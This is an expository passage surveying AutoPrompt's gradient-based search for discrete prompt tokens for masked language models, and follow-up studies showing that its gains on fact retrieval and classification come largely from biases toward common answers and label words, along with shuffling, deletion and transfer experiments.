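People wrote the templates discussed so far, usually with some idea of what the words would convey to the model. An automatic search tries vocabulary items and keeps the ones that make correct answers more probable, regardless of their meaning. If masked models respond to descriptions of a task, one might expect such a search to find them.

In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used gradient search to find trigger tokens for frozen BERT and RoBERTa models. The resulting templates beat hand-written ones in most of their tests, but few of the templates look like descriptions of anything.

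### How the search works

For film reviews, the template is "[review] [T] [T] [T] [T] [T] [MASK].", where each [T] holds one trigger token. The same trigger tokens are used for every review. Each [T] starts as a mask token, so the search has no phrase to build on. The search then replaces the tokens one at a time.

Trying every token in a 30,000-token vocabulary at one position would take 30,000 runs of the model for each batch of examples, and five positions allow about 2.4 × 10²² combinations. The search uses a gradient to avoid most of this work. Each token enters the network as a vector, called its embedding. The gradient measures how fast the log-probability of the correct label would change if that vector moved slightly in any direction.

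Let e be the embedding of the current token in one position, e_w the embedding of a candidate token w, and g the gradient of the log-probability with respect to e. Write p(y | e) for the probability of the correct label y when the position holds e and the rest of the input stays the same. Then

$$\log p(y \mid e_w) \approx \log p(y \mid e) + (e_w - e)^\top g$$

Only the product of e_w and g depends on the candidate, so the search can rank the whole vocabulary by that product and keep the k highest items:

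$$V_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k}\ \left[ e_w^\top g \right]$$

Each round of the search goes as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward on a batch of labelled examples to get the gradient at one trigger position.
2. Score every vocabulary item by the dot product of its embedding with the gradient.
3. Shortlist the k items with the highest scores. Shin and colleagues used values of k between 10 and 100.
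4. Put each shortlisted item into the position in turn, and run the model forward on a separate batch.
5. Keep the item that gives the correct labels the highest probability.

The researchers tested the prompt on held-out examples after each round and chose the best prompt from the whole search. For film reviews, trying the various settings took two days on eight graphics cards.

The fourth step is necessary because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and replacing one token with another can be a large one. Suppose that embeddings have just two dimensions, that the position holds a mask token with embedding (0, 0), and that an embedding (a, b) in that position gives

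$$\log p = -0.2 - 0.5(a-1)^2 - 0.25(b-1)^2$$

The log-probability at (0, 0) is −0.95, which is a probability of 0.39, and the gradient there is (1, 0.5). Here are four invented candidates:

| Candidate | Embedding | Dot product | Log-probability after the swap | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lamp | (3, 0) | 3.0 | −2.45 | 0.09 |
| totally | (1, 1) | 1.5 | −0.20 | 0.82 |
| the | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.70 | 0.50 |
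| seven | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | −2.20 | 0.11 |

With k = 2, the shortlist is "lamp" and "totally". "Lamp" ranks first, with a predicted log-probability of −0.95 + 3 = 2.05, which is impossible because a log-probability can't exceed 0. The log-probability does rise at first in the direction of "lamp", but "lamp" is so far from the current embedding that it lies past the peak. The forward pass computes the actual log-probabilities, and "totally" has the higher one, so the search picks it. "The" would also have been an improvement, but it wasn't on the shortlist, so the search can miss good tokens.

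The search maximises only the probability of the correct label, so it scores "ediatric", a piece of "pediatric", the same way as a whole word. It also judges each token by its effect alongside the tokens already in the other positions, whether or not they form a phrase. The search could still return a readable template if one happened to score highest, but readable sequences are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and many unreadable ones may score just as well.

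### Accuracy with frozen models

For SST-2, Shin and colleagues wrote one manual prompt before running any search, so the results couldn't influence it. The template was "[review] this movie was [MASK]." and the label words were "fantastic" and "terrible". With this prompt, RoBERTa-large scored 85.2% and the smaller BERT-base 63.2%. With searched prompts, they scored 91.4% and 82.3%. A RoBERTa classifier with all its weights tuned scored 96.7%.

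RoBERTa's best template was "[review] atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally [MASK]." Film critics write about atmosphere and dialogue, and "totally" often comes before an adjective, so a reader might well guess that the template concerns reviews. It's much harder to see why "Clone" is there, or why anyone would expect the template to outperform "this movie was". Another template from the same paper, "Writing academicswhere overseas will appear", is even harder to interpret. Shin and colleagues say that their prompts "lack interpretability" compared with human-designed ones.

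The trigger tokens may not account for all of the increase in accuracy. The search also chose the label words, and it could use up to five per class, while the manual prompt had one. Going from one label word per class to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about 10 points, whereas changing the number of trigger tokens had little effect. With RoBERTa, the searched prompt was only 6 points more accurate than the manual one, so the label words could explain the entire difference.

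The researchers also tested prompts on natural language inference (NLI). On a version of the SICK-E dataset with three equally common classes, RoBERTa reached 69.3% accuracy with a searched prompt, about twice the 33% expected from guessing. On RTE, however, neither manual nor searched prompts did much better than chance in preliminary tests.

Fact retrieval gives a cleaner comparison because it needs no label words. For each of LAMA's 41 relations, Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 training facts that were not in the test set and searched for one template. BERT-base ranked the right answer first for 43.3% of facts with seven trigger tokens and 42.9% with five. The figure was 31.1% with Petroni and colleagues' manual templates and 34.1% with the best single templates from LPAQA, a collection that other researchers made by mining Wikipedia and paraphrasing.

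With five trigger tokens, the searched templates beat the manual ones on 35 of the 41 relations. Nearly half of the total gain came from the five relations where the manual templates scored below 1%: occupation, musical genre, religion, citizenship and the position an athlete plays.

At least one of those manual templates is poor. For citizenship it was "[person] is [MASK] citizen", and LAMA expects the name of a country, as in "Jens Evensen is Norway citizen". BERT filled the blank with "Danish", which fits the grammar better but refers to the wrong country. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that LPAQA's wording, "[person] is a citizen of [MASK]", raised accuracy on this relation from 0 to 41.5%. The searched template reached 45.8%, so a grammatical template was enough to get most of the improvement.

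### Trigger tokens that seem to fit the task

Some searched templates contain words clearly related to the task. For the position an athlete plays, the manual template was "[person] plays in [MASK] position", and the search found "[person] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [MASK]". Shin and colleagues note that the searched template is ungrammatical but contains tokens directly related to sports.

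It does, but those tokens look more like possible answers than a description of the relation. Striker is a position in football, and "baseman" is part of the name of three positions in baseball. None of the five tokens means "plays" or "position". Someone who continued the list would write another position, which is the right kind of answer, without considering who the athlete is.

The search could have put a common answer in the template itself. If "midfielder" is the most common answer, a template that contains the word might lead the model to repeat it. To prevent what they call "cheating", Shin and colleagues banned proper nouns as trigger tokens, along with every token that was a correct answer in the training facts.

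The ban applies to individual vocabulary items, so the search can still use closely related words. The most common occupation in the training facts is "politician", and the search's template for occupation is "supporters studied politicians musician turned". The ban did not exclude "politicians" because the plural is a separate vocabulary item. For employers, where the most common answer is IBM, the search found "1987adeNBC computing succeeded". This template contains "computing", which is closely associated with IBM, and "NBC", the name of another company, so the filter for proper nouns evidently missed some.

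Words related to the answers still appear as trigger tokens because banning the answers changes which tokens are permitted but not the objective. Any permitted token that makes the common answers more probable still improves the score, so related words are an obvious substitute.

A few templates include something like a description of the relation. The one for citizenship ends in "internationally representing", and Shin and colleagues found "defy trademarks of namesake manufacturer" for a product's maker. But descriptive words don't reliably indicate accuracy. For "capital of", the search produced "boasts native territory traditionally called", which reads better than most of its templates. BERT scored 63.3% with it, compared with 81.1% for "is the capital of".

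### Recalling facts or guessing common answers

Like Petroni and colleagues, Shin and colleagues treated a frozen model's accuracy as a lower bound on what it had learned in pretraining, reasoning that a prompt adds hardly anything to the model. Zhong and colleagues questioned whether accuracy is still a lower bound when the prompt is learned from training data.

Five trigger tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry at most about 74 bits of information. That is far too little to store 1,000 facts, but more than enough to single out one common answer.

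Guessing common answers gets many LAMA facts right. French is the answer for 60% of the native-language facts, and Antarctica for 72% of the facts about continents. Zhong and colleagues found that always giving the most common training answer for a relation scored 17.3% on average. A naive Bayes classifier, which also counts how often each word in a subject's name goes with each answer, scored 24.6%. From the training facts alone, it could predict that a subject with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, or that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

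To test whether a prompt can exploit such patterns, they ran the search on networks that could not contain any facts. One control used BERT's architecture with random weights throughout, and the other randomised only the embeddings, which also serve as the output layer. Any success must therefore come from the facts used to train the prompt.

On the fully random network, AutoPrompt scored 0%, while OptiPrompt, the researchers' own method for training continuous prompts, scored close to 20%. With random embeddings, AutoPrompt averaged about 4%, mostly by eliciting the most common answer, and reached 57.5% on continents.

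AutoPrompt's score of zero with a random network doesn't rule out that it exploits answer frequencies, because a random network is probably much harder to steer with vocabulary tokens than a trained one. With the trained BERT, the templates that Shin and colleagues published produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time for six relations.

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact counted as easy if at least one of three models could predict it from the training facts: the naive Bayes classifier, a tuned BERT that started from random weights, or a tuned BERT that started from random embeddings. That left 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. The table shows accuracy in percent for the six relations.

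| Relation | Trigger tokens | Usual answer | Searched, easy facts | Searched, hard facts | Manual, hard facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genre | freaking genre orchestra fiction acid | jazz | 96.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Position played | played colors skier ↔ defensive | midfielder | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Occupation | supporters studied politicians musician turned | politician | 29.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
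| Employer | 1987adeNBC computing succeeded | IBM | 53.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Instrument | playingdrum concertoative electric | piano | 87.7 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Position held | explorers voting municipal → consecrated | bishop | 55.3 | 2.1 | 5.1 |

The searched template raised accuracy on the position an athlete plays from 0.5% to 41.7%, one of the largest gains in the benchmark. It got all the easy facts right and none of the hard ones. Midfielders also make up 41.7% of the test set, so the template evidently makes BERT call almost everyone a midfielder. Like the "ediatric striker" template, which Shin and colleagues quote elsewhere in their paper for the same relation, it surrounds the blank with sporting words and ends in "defensive".

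Across all relations, the searched templates scored 68.2% on easy facts, against 41.5% for the manual ones. On hard facts, they scored 26.7%, against 24.3%. Easy facts account for roughly five sixths of the gain when each group is weighted by its number of facts.

The split between easy and hard facts doesn't identify which facts BERT knows. BERT may have learned an easily guessed fact in pretraining, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some hard facts may follow from patterns their three models missed. The average gain on hard facts is small, but the templates differ widely on some relations. On hard citizenship facts, the manual template scored 0%, LPAQA's scored 31.9%, and the searched template, which ends in "internationally representing", scored 43.1%. The search does seem to have found something useful there.

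Shin and colleagues acknowledge that, with unbalanced training data, their prompts often just raise the probability of the most common label, and they suggest rebalancing the data. Their objective, which is to maximize the probability of the correct label, makes this likely. *RLPrompt*, which searches for prompts by reinforcement learning, does not use that probability as its reward because the search may find prompts that make one class very probable whatever the input. Its reward depends instead on how far the correct label is ahead of the strongest alternative, with a large bonus for getting the example right.

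Readable templates can also encode common answers. For the office a person has held, the manual template was "[person] has the position of [MASK]", and LPAQA's template added "a" before the blank. A reader could not have predicted the effect of this change from the wording. Zhong and colleagues found that the added "a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops.

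### Removing the subject

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested more directly how much the answer depends on the template alone. They replaced the subject with a mask, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and recorded the probabilities BERT-large gave to words in the second blank. They did this for manual, mined and AutoPrompt templates.

For all three kinds of template, these probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution of BERT's answers on complete questions in more than half of the relations. If BERT were looking up facts, they should have little to do with its answers about particular people. The complete questions came from WIKI-UNI, which Cao and colleagues built with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with every answer equally common within a relation. The five most common correct answers for a relation cover 48% of the facts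 in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI, but BERT's five most common predictions covered 58% on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI. With manual templates, its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

Cao and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude that good results on LAMA come mainly from prompts that happen to match its answers. The most common answer covers only 1.7% of WIKI-UNI's facts on average, so a template that always produced one answer could not have scored anywhere near 16.5%. The subject's name must account for most of that score, although BERT may just be recognising an Italian-sounding name and answering "Rome". Their own phrase, "guided guessing", describes the results better.

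They also measured how closely each kind of template matched LAMA, using the KL divergence between the distribution of answers the model predicts from a template without a subject and the distribution of correct answers in the dataset. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

| Templates | Accuracy on LAMA (%) | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
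| Manual | 30.36 | 12.27 |
| Mined | 39.49 | 10.40 |
| AutoPrompt | 40.36 | 10.27 |

Three averages are thin evidence for a general rule, but the individual templates show that choosing by meaning can lead a reader to the worse one. For where people worked, the manual template "[person] used to work in [MASK]" scored 11.0%, with a divergence of 19.07, while the mined template "[person] was born in [MASK]" scored 40.3%, with a divergence of 2.21. For citizenship, the mined template "[person] returned to [MASK]" scored 43.6%. Both mined templates are readable but describe the wrong relation, although the first one's higher score may not be wholly spurious, because birthplace is a reasonable clue to where someone worked.

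Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, tried to remove the template's contribution. Let v(x) be the model's output vector at the blank for subject x, and v(∅) the vector at the blank when a mask replaces the subject. They subtracted one from the other,

$$\tilde{v}(x) = v(x) - v(\varnothing)$$

and passed the result to the word-predicting layer as usual. They also let the model choose only among answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy in percent.

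| Test | Manual templates | AutoPrompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAMA, always giving the template's top answer | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| LAMA | 37.1 | 43.9 |
| LAMA, after subtraction | 32.4 | 33.4 |
| WIKI-UNI | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| WIKI-UNI, after subtraction | 24.2 | 24.7 |

The subtraction reduces AutoPrompt's lead on LAMA from 6.8 points to 1.0. On WIKI-UNI, its lead was never more than about half a point, and the manual templates were slightly ahead with BERT-large and RoBERTa-large before the subtraction.

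Subtraction also penalises common answers that are correct, and knowing which answers are common is a kind of knowledge. But it improved accuracy on WIKI-UNI by about 4 points for both kinds of template, so the template's influence had evidently kept BERT from retrieving some facts. For example, BERT gave the religion of Albanians as "Christian" before the subtraction and "Muslim" after it.

The effect of restricting candidates to answers of the right type may help to explain the near-answers. AutoPrompt's lead over manual templates was about 12 points in Shin and colleagues' experiment, which didn't use this restriction, and about 7 points in an experiment that did. The experiments differ in other ways, but one plausible reason for the smaller lead is that words like "striker" and "baseman" indicate what type of word belongs in the blank, which is no longer an advantage when all the candidates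 are positions.

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues supports this. When they put ten solved examples before each question, accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples mostly helped BERT choose the right type of answer. Among candidates of that type, the correct one moved up in 33% of cases and down in 31%, so the examples hardly helped BERT choose between them. Near-answers in a template might act as very short examples. If so, some of AutoPrompt's gain would come from identifying the type and some from favouring the most common answer of that type, and neither requires BERT to know more about the subject.

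Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, also found this kind of bias in both discrete and continuous optimised prompts, and improved accuracy by reducing it. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) used many differently worded prompts for each fact and found that models hold more facts than even the best single template reveals, so the bias doesn't mean that masked models hold few facts.

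### When the sentence gives a different answer

The blank can also test whether a model uses information given in the prompt. In their relation-extraction test, Shin and colleagues put a sentence stating the fact before the subject and trigger tokens, so the model only had to copy the answer. BERT was right 90.7% of the time with templates found by gradient search and 69.1% with LAMA's manual ones. A network trained specifically for relation extraction scored 58.0%.

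They then replaced the answer in each sentence with a random alternative. For example, in a sentence about the actor Ryo Kase, they changed his birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and "Yorkshire" became the correct answer.

| Model and templates | Original sentences (%) | Altered sentences (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT with searched templates | 90.7 | 56.4 |
| RoBERTa with searched templates | 60.3 | 29.0 |
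| BERT with LPAQA's templates | 76.6 | 30.8 |
| BERT with manual templates | 69.1 | 28.0 |
| Trained relation extractor | 58.0 | 58.8 |

The trained extractor was unaffected, but the masked models lost between 31 and 46 points. Shin and colleagues conclude that a good part of the original accuracy came from facts the models already knew, not from the sentences. A tendency to give common answers could cause a similar drop, since a random alternative is less likely to be the answer the template favours. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in either case the models often weren't using the sentence.

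In this test, BERT kept 62% of its original accuracy with the searched templates and about 40% with each of the readable sets. So something in the trigger tokens made BERT rely more on the sentence than "was born in" did, even though no reader would take them for an instruction to copy from that sentence.

### Whether searched prompts beat manual ones

Searched templates score clearly higher than manual ones on LAMA. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, but also found that searched templates lose accuracy on models other than the one used in the search. However, Xu and colleagues' results suggest that most of the advantage comes from LAMA's unbalanced answers, and that AutoPrompt retrieves facts about as well as the manual templates.

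The most direct comparison for classification is in *Revisiting Automated Prompting* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). It tested manual prompts, AutoPrompt, a method with continuous prompts, and an ordinary classifier, all using RoBERTa-large. The six datasets covered sentiment, NLI and related tasks, spam, and hateful tweets, with 8, 16, 100 or 1,000 training examples per class. Across the 24 combinations of dataset and training size, manual prompts had the highest average score in 13 and the second highest in 8. AutoPrompt beat manual prompts in only 3.

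AutoPrompt sometimes scored far below the manual prompt. On one version of MNLI, with 100 examples per class, it scored 42.3%, compared with 74.1% for the manual prompt. On SST-2, with 16 examples per class, the scores were 70.1% and 86.9%. The gap usually narrowed as the number of examples grew, and with 1,000 per class on SST-2, AutoPrompt was slightly ahead, at 92.5% to 92.3%.

Zhou and colleagues selected their simple manual prompts by trying four to six per dataset, with 16 examples per class, and keeping the best. That seems fair, because an automatic search involves much more selection.

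These results are weaker evidence against trigger tokens than they appear. Shin and colleagues designed AutoPrompt for frozen models, but Zhou and colleagues tuned the model's weights, which may let a model compensate for a poor template. AutoPrompt also had to find its own label words from the same few examples. With 16 examples per class on MNLI, it chose "OWN", "hypocritical" and "examiner" where the manual prompt had "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". Zhou and colleagues suggest that such label words may not suit the whole dataset. The experiment doesn't show how well AutoPrompt's templates would have worked with sensible label words.

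*RLPrompt* comes closer to testing the template alone. It used a frozen RoBERTa-large, 16 examples per class and label words fixed in advance. Its five-token prompts beat manual prompts on all the main classification datasets, and they beat AutoPrompt's too. The paper attributes AutoPrompt's weakness to unstable training. Search can therefore find better templates for a frozen model than people write, even from few examples, but Shin and colleagues' gradient method isn't a reliable way to find them. The tokens *RLPrompt* found are no more readable than AutoPrompt's.

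Researchers now mostly treat AutoPrompt as a forerunner. *LatentPrompt* (2025) credits it with pioneering gradient-guided search for discrete prompts, but notes that it needs access to the model's gradients, which companies that offer large models over the internet generally don't provide. A popular alternative for these models is called "textual gradients", in which a language model criticises a prompt in words and then rewrites it. The resulting prompts are usually readable. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such methods often improve performance, but that the comparison with gradients does not accurately explain how they behave.

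## Shuffling, deleting and transferring trigger tokens

A reader can't easily tell which tokens in a searched template, such as "[person] supporters studied politicians musician turned [MASK]", raise the accuracy, or how. Researchers can learn more by shuffling the tokens, deleting some of them, or moving the whole template to a different model or dataset, and then measuring what changes.

If a template works just as well after shuffling, the model is using the template's tokens as an unordered collection. If accuracy falls, position matters, but this doesn't show that the model was using a phrase, because one token may just need to be next to the blank. Deletion can identify such a token. If accuracy doesn't fall when a token is deleted, that token was contributing little, at least while the others were present. Transferring a template to another model tests how general its content is. BERT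 and RoBERTa split words into tokens differently and were trained on partly different text, so a template that exploits a quirk of BERT should fail on RoBERTa, while one that uses ordinary English should mostly still work.

Shuffling results are the easiest to misinterpret, because masked models perform well on shuffled English. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested a RoBERTa-large model tuned on MNLI, shuffling the words of each test example in 100 ways. The model labelled at least one shuffled version correctly for 98.7% of examples, compared with 90.6% accuracy on the originals. One success in 100 is a lenient standard, but the model evidently can often label examples correctly without their original word order.

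Word order usually adds little meaning. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) found that the words of an English sentence can rarely be rearranged to say something substantially different. A template that still works after its words are shuffled could therefore be working through their meanings.

Word order also seems to matter less in pretraining than one might expect. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports that RoBERTa models pretrained on sentences with shuffled words, and then tuned on normal text, scored only 3.3 points lower on average than normally pretrained models. But *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found that models pretrained on shuffled text still retain information about the original order. This is partly because earlier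 researchers shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, which kept the pieces of each word together. Shuffling trigger tokens can break up words as well as phrases.

### Shuffling templates for NLI

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues compared AutoPrompt with a manual prompt on two three-class NLI datasets, MNLI and the small CommitmentBank. They used RoBERTa-large and drew four training sets of 200 examples from each dataset.

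For each training set, AutoPrompt found ten trigger tokens and three label words per class. One of the templates for CommitmentBank was "[premise] [MASK] diagnoses undert fueling Hist setups prev bound advertisers paper records [hypothesis]". The manual prompt was "[hypothesis]? | [MASK], [premise]", with "yes", "no" and "maybe" as label words.

The researchers measured the effect of each change by the rate of degradation, which is the share of the original accuracy that the change removes. If ā is the average accuracy of the original prompts and ā* the average accuracy after the change, then

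$$\text{rate of degradation} = \frac{\bar{a} - \bar{a}^*}{\bar{a}} = 1 - \frac{\bar{a}^*}{\bar{a}}$$

A rate of 0.5 means that accuracy fell by half, and a negative rate means that it improved. The researchers shuffled each prompt's tokens ten times and averaged the results.

| Dataset | Prompt | Original accuracy (%) | Shuffled accuracy (%) | Rate of degradation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
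| CommitmentBank | AutoPrompt | 68.3 | 54.2 | 0.21 |
| CommitmentBank | Manual | 95.1 | 92.7 | 0.03 |
| MNLI | AutoPrompt | 37.7 | 34.3 | 0.10 |
| MNLI | Manual | 65.5 | 59.3 | 0.09 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that AutoPrompt's templates depend strongly on token order. They were surprised that the manual prompt depends so little on token order, because they expected shuffling to change the prompt's meaning.

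But the manual template's three tokens are a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma, so there is hardly any meaning for shuffling to change. Three tokens also have only six possible orders, including the original, so about one random shuffle in six would change nothing. The experiment can't show whether shuffling would hurt a template of English words less than it hurts trigger tokens.

AutoPrompt also leaves RoBERTa frozen, so everything specific to the task has to come from the trigger tokens and label words. The manual prompt is used with a model tuned on 200 examples, which has already learned the task and may depend little on the template. Shuffling would therefore probably hurt the frozen model more, whatever the wording of its template. A fairer test would shuffle a wordy manual template and one found by search in the same frozen model.

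The CommitmentBank test set is also very small. It probably has 56 examples, because the accuracies of the four AutoPrompt templates (57.1%, 69.6%, 71.4% and 75.0%) are all multiples of 1/56. The 14-point fall after shuffling is then about eight examples per template, and the manual prompt's loss is little more than one example. The fall for the AutoPrompt templates is probably a real effect, because accuracy fell for all four as the shuffled order moved further from the original.

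On MNLI, the two rates of degradation are almost the same, but this is misleading because AutoPrompt was only slightly better than guessing before shuffling. Guessing among three classes gives about 33% accuracy. Measured from that level, shuffling removed about three quarters of AutoPrompt's small advantage and a fifth of the manual prompt's much larger one.

The same problem affects a test in which annotators edited the hypotheses. For example, they changed "The Wither's only had daughters" to "The Wither's had a boy", which reversed the correct label. On CommitmentBank examples with label-reversing edits, accuracy fell from 54.5% to about 42% with AutoPrompt and from 95.5% to about 42% with the manual prompt. The rate of degradation was therefore 0.22 for AutoPrompt and 0.56 for the manual prompt. Ishibashi and colleagues describe AutoPrompt as more robust, but it lost less because it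 started with lower accuracy.

### Deleting tokens from NLI templates

Ishibashi and colleagues then deleted one token at a time. On CommitmentBank, AutoPrompt's accuracy fell from 68.3% to between 59.4% and 65.6%, depending on the position. No single position was essential, and the differences between positions amount to a few test examples at most. Deleting the last seven of the ten tokens lowered accuracy to 51.3%. On MNLI, deleting any one token changed AutoPrompt's accuracy by at most about one point, as one would expect of a template that had little effect to begin with.

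The results for random deletion are harder to trust. Deleting one token at random, over 100 trials, supposedly left 56.7% accuracy on CommitmentBank. This is lower than the result for any individual position, and the ten positions average 62.9%, so the figures can't all be right. The researchers also describe discrete prompts as highly sensitive to deletion in their abstract but as relatively robust to it in their conclusion.

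With the manual prompt, the tuned model scored 94.6% on CommitmentBank with all three punctuation marks deleted, almost the same as when they were present. On MNLI, deleting only the comma after the blank reduced accuracy from 65.5% to 55.4%, but deleting the same comma on CommitmentBank raised accuracy slightly. No one could have predicted this difference between the two NLI datasets from reading the template.

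### Moving prompts between datasets

If a prompt captures what NLI is, it should work on more than one NLI dataset. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this by training on one dataset and evaluating on the other.

| Prompt and training data | Accuracy on CommitmentBank (%) | Accuracy on MNLI (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPrompt, CommitmentBank | 68.3 | 36.1 |
| AutoPrompt, MNLI | 42.9 | 37.7 |
| Manual, CommitmentBank | 95.1 | 43.4 |
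| Manual, MNLI | 43.8 | 65.5 |

The paper compares accuracies along each row. Prompts from CommitmentBank lost 47% of their accuracy on MNLI, and the paper concludes that AutoPrompt's prompts generalise poorly. But this comparison mixes the effect of the transfer with the difference in difficulty between the datasets. Comparing prompts on the same test set is more informative. On MNLI, the prompts from CommitmentBank were only 1.6 points behind those found on MNLI itself, since neither worked. On CommitmentBank, the prompts from MNLI were 25 points behind, which is better evidence of poor transfer, though the search on MNLI had not found good prompts to transfer. The paper gives this transfer a rate of degradation of 0.12, but the rate should be negative because accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%.

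The manual prompt also transferred badly, even though its template and label words were the same on both datasets. Only the tuned weights differed, so they must have caused the poor transfer. A cross-dataset test of a tuned model therefore mostly measures what the weights learned and gives little information about the prompt.

Fact-retrieval experiments keep the models frozen, and testing on a second dataset gives clearer results. AutoPrompt's large lead over manual templates on LAMA nearly vanished on WIKI-UNI, where every answer to a relation is equally common. For each kind of template Cao and colleagues tested, BERT's answer distributions on the two datasets correlated above 0.8 in more than half of the relations, even though the correct answers were distributed very differently. The templates evidently biased BERT toward similar answers on both datasets, which likely explains why AutoPrompt's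 lead shrank.

Wang and colleagues found that AutoPrompt's templates influence the ranking of answers more than manual templates do. They compared the correct answer's rank in complete questions with its rank when a mask replaced the subject. The correlation was 0.38 for AutoPrompt and 0.26 for manual templates. Among questions the model got wrong, it was 0.42 and 0.26, respectively.

### Shuffling and deleting in fact retrieval

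Rakotonirina and colleagues provide the better evidence on trigger tokens. They ran AutoPrompt on 15 frozen models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, to find five-token templates for LAMA's 41 relations. To make the scores comparable, they kept only facts whose answers were among the 11,511 vocabulary items that all the models shared.

BERT-base scored 50.1% with its searched templates and 34.8% with LAMA's manual ones. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scored 26.9%.

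Shuffling the tokens in BERT-base's searched templates cut their accuracy to 11.5%, which is 23% of the original. T5-large, using its own templates, kept 36% of its accuracy. GPT-2 medium kept 32%, but it had scored only 18.6% before shuffling. The results after shuffling are averages over ten shuffles.

With shuffled templates, BERT-base scores far below a baseline that always gives the most common answer, so the words in a template evidently have to be in the right places. Many searched templates contain words related to the likely answers. If these words helped only by introducing the topic, wherever they stood, BERT should still have given the common answers after shuffling.

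The researchers also deleted one token at a time. BERT-base's accuracy depended most on the end of the template and fell sharply without the last token. The other models' templates showed the same tendency to some degree, though deletions affected T5-large's less. Rakotonirina and colleagues find this dependence on the end remarkable because the part of the network that processes the template has no built-in bias toward it. But AutoPrompt's blank always follows the last trigger token, so the end of the template is also nearest the blank.

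This makes the shuffling result harder to interpret, since a random order moves the last of five tokens away from the blank four times out of five. Much of the loss could come from that one displacement. For next-word models, *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports that shuffled prompts seldom reproduce the original output even when the last token stays in place. The same experiment would be easy to run on BERT and would show how much the order of the other tokens matters.

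The ends of the templates are also easier to understand than the beginnings. BERT-base's template for where something is located was "contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in", and its template for a product's maker was "isn altitudes binary marketed by". Someone who saw only "headquartered in [MASK]" or "marketed by [MASK]" would know roughly what to put in the blank. These endings play the same role as "is located in" and "is produced by" in the manual templates. Shuffling would separate "marketed" from "by", or put "altitudes" next to the blank, which would make the blank harder for a person to fill too.

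Other endings make sense because they form a familiar English phrase with the most common answer. This is true of five of the six templates that made BERT give that answer almost every time: "acid jazz", "defensive midfielder", "turned politician", "electric piano" and "consecrated bishop". Zhong and colleagues found that the template ending in "consecrated" made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. The search couldn't use answers as trigger tokens, but it could still use the first half of a phrase that ends in one. Such a token has to come directly before the blank, because "acid" suggests "jazz" only as the next word. This would help to explain why the last token matters so much and why shuffling is so damaging, although six templates are too few to show how common the pattern is.

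These endings are readable once someone points out the phrase. A person who noticed it could correctly predict BERT's output, but only because the template reveals the answer.

### Moving templates between models

Rakotonirina and colleagues also used each model's templates on the other models. The table shows accuracy on the five masked models other than BERT-base. DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa are smaller models trained to imitate BERT and RoBERTa.

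| Model | Manual templates (%) | Templates found on BERT-base (%) | Templates found on the same model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 35.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
| DistilBERT | 6.8 | 15.8 | 29.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 26.4 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6 | 37.8 | 44.1 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 23.8 | 31.7 | 41.2 |

BERT-base's templates beat the manual ones on all five masked models, by 8 points on average, and fell short of the models' own templates by another 8. About half of the gain from searching therefore carried over, so the templates must contain something that isn't specific to BERT-base. The researchers describe generalisation across models as quite poor overall, which seems too harsh for masked models.

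The evidence for poor transfer comes more from the other kinds of model. Across all 15 models, including BERT-base itself, BERT-base's templates averaged 26.9%, the same as always giving the most common answer. Without BERT-base, the average is 25.2%. The four GPT-2 models pull the average down, but they scored below 20% even with templates found using the same model.

But successful transfer doesn't mean that a template describes its relation. The phrase "acid jazz" is as common in RoBERTa's training text as in BERT's, so a template that gives away the answer could transfer very well. Moving a template to another model can rule out quirks of the first model, but ruling out quirks of the dataset requires a dataset with different answers.

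To get templates that transfer better, Rakotonirina and colleagues used one model's gradients to propose candidate tokens and another model to choose among them. With BERT-base proposing and T5-large choosing, the average over 15 models rose to 29.5%. On the 13 models that took no part in this search, the new templates averaged 27.4%, which is higher than the 24.7% for BERT-base's own templates but barely above the 26.9% for always giving the most common answer. With T5-large proposing and GPT-2 medium choosing, the average over 15 models was only 16.0%, so using two models doesn't guarantee better transfer.

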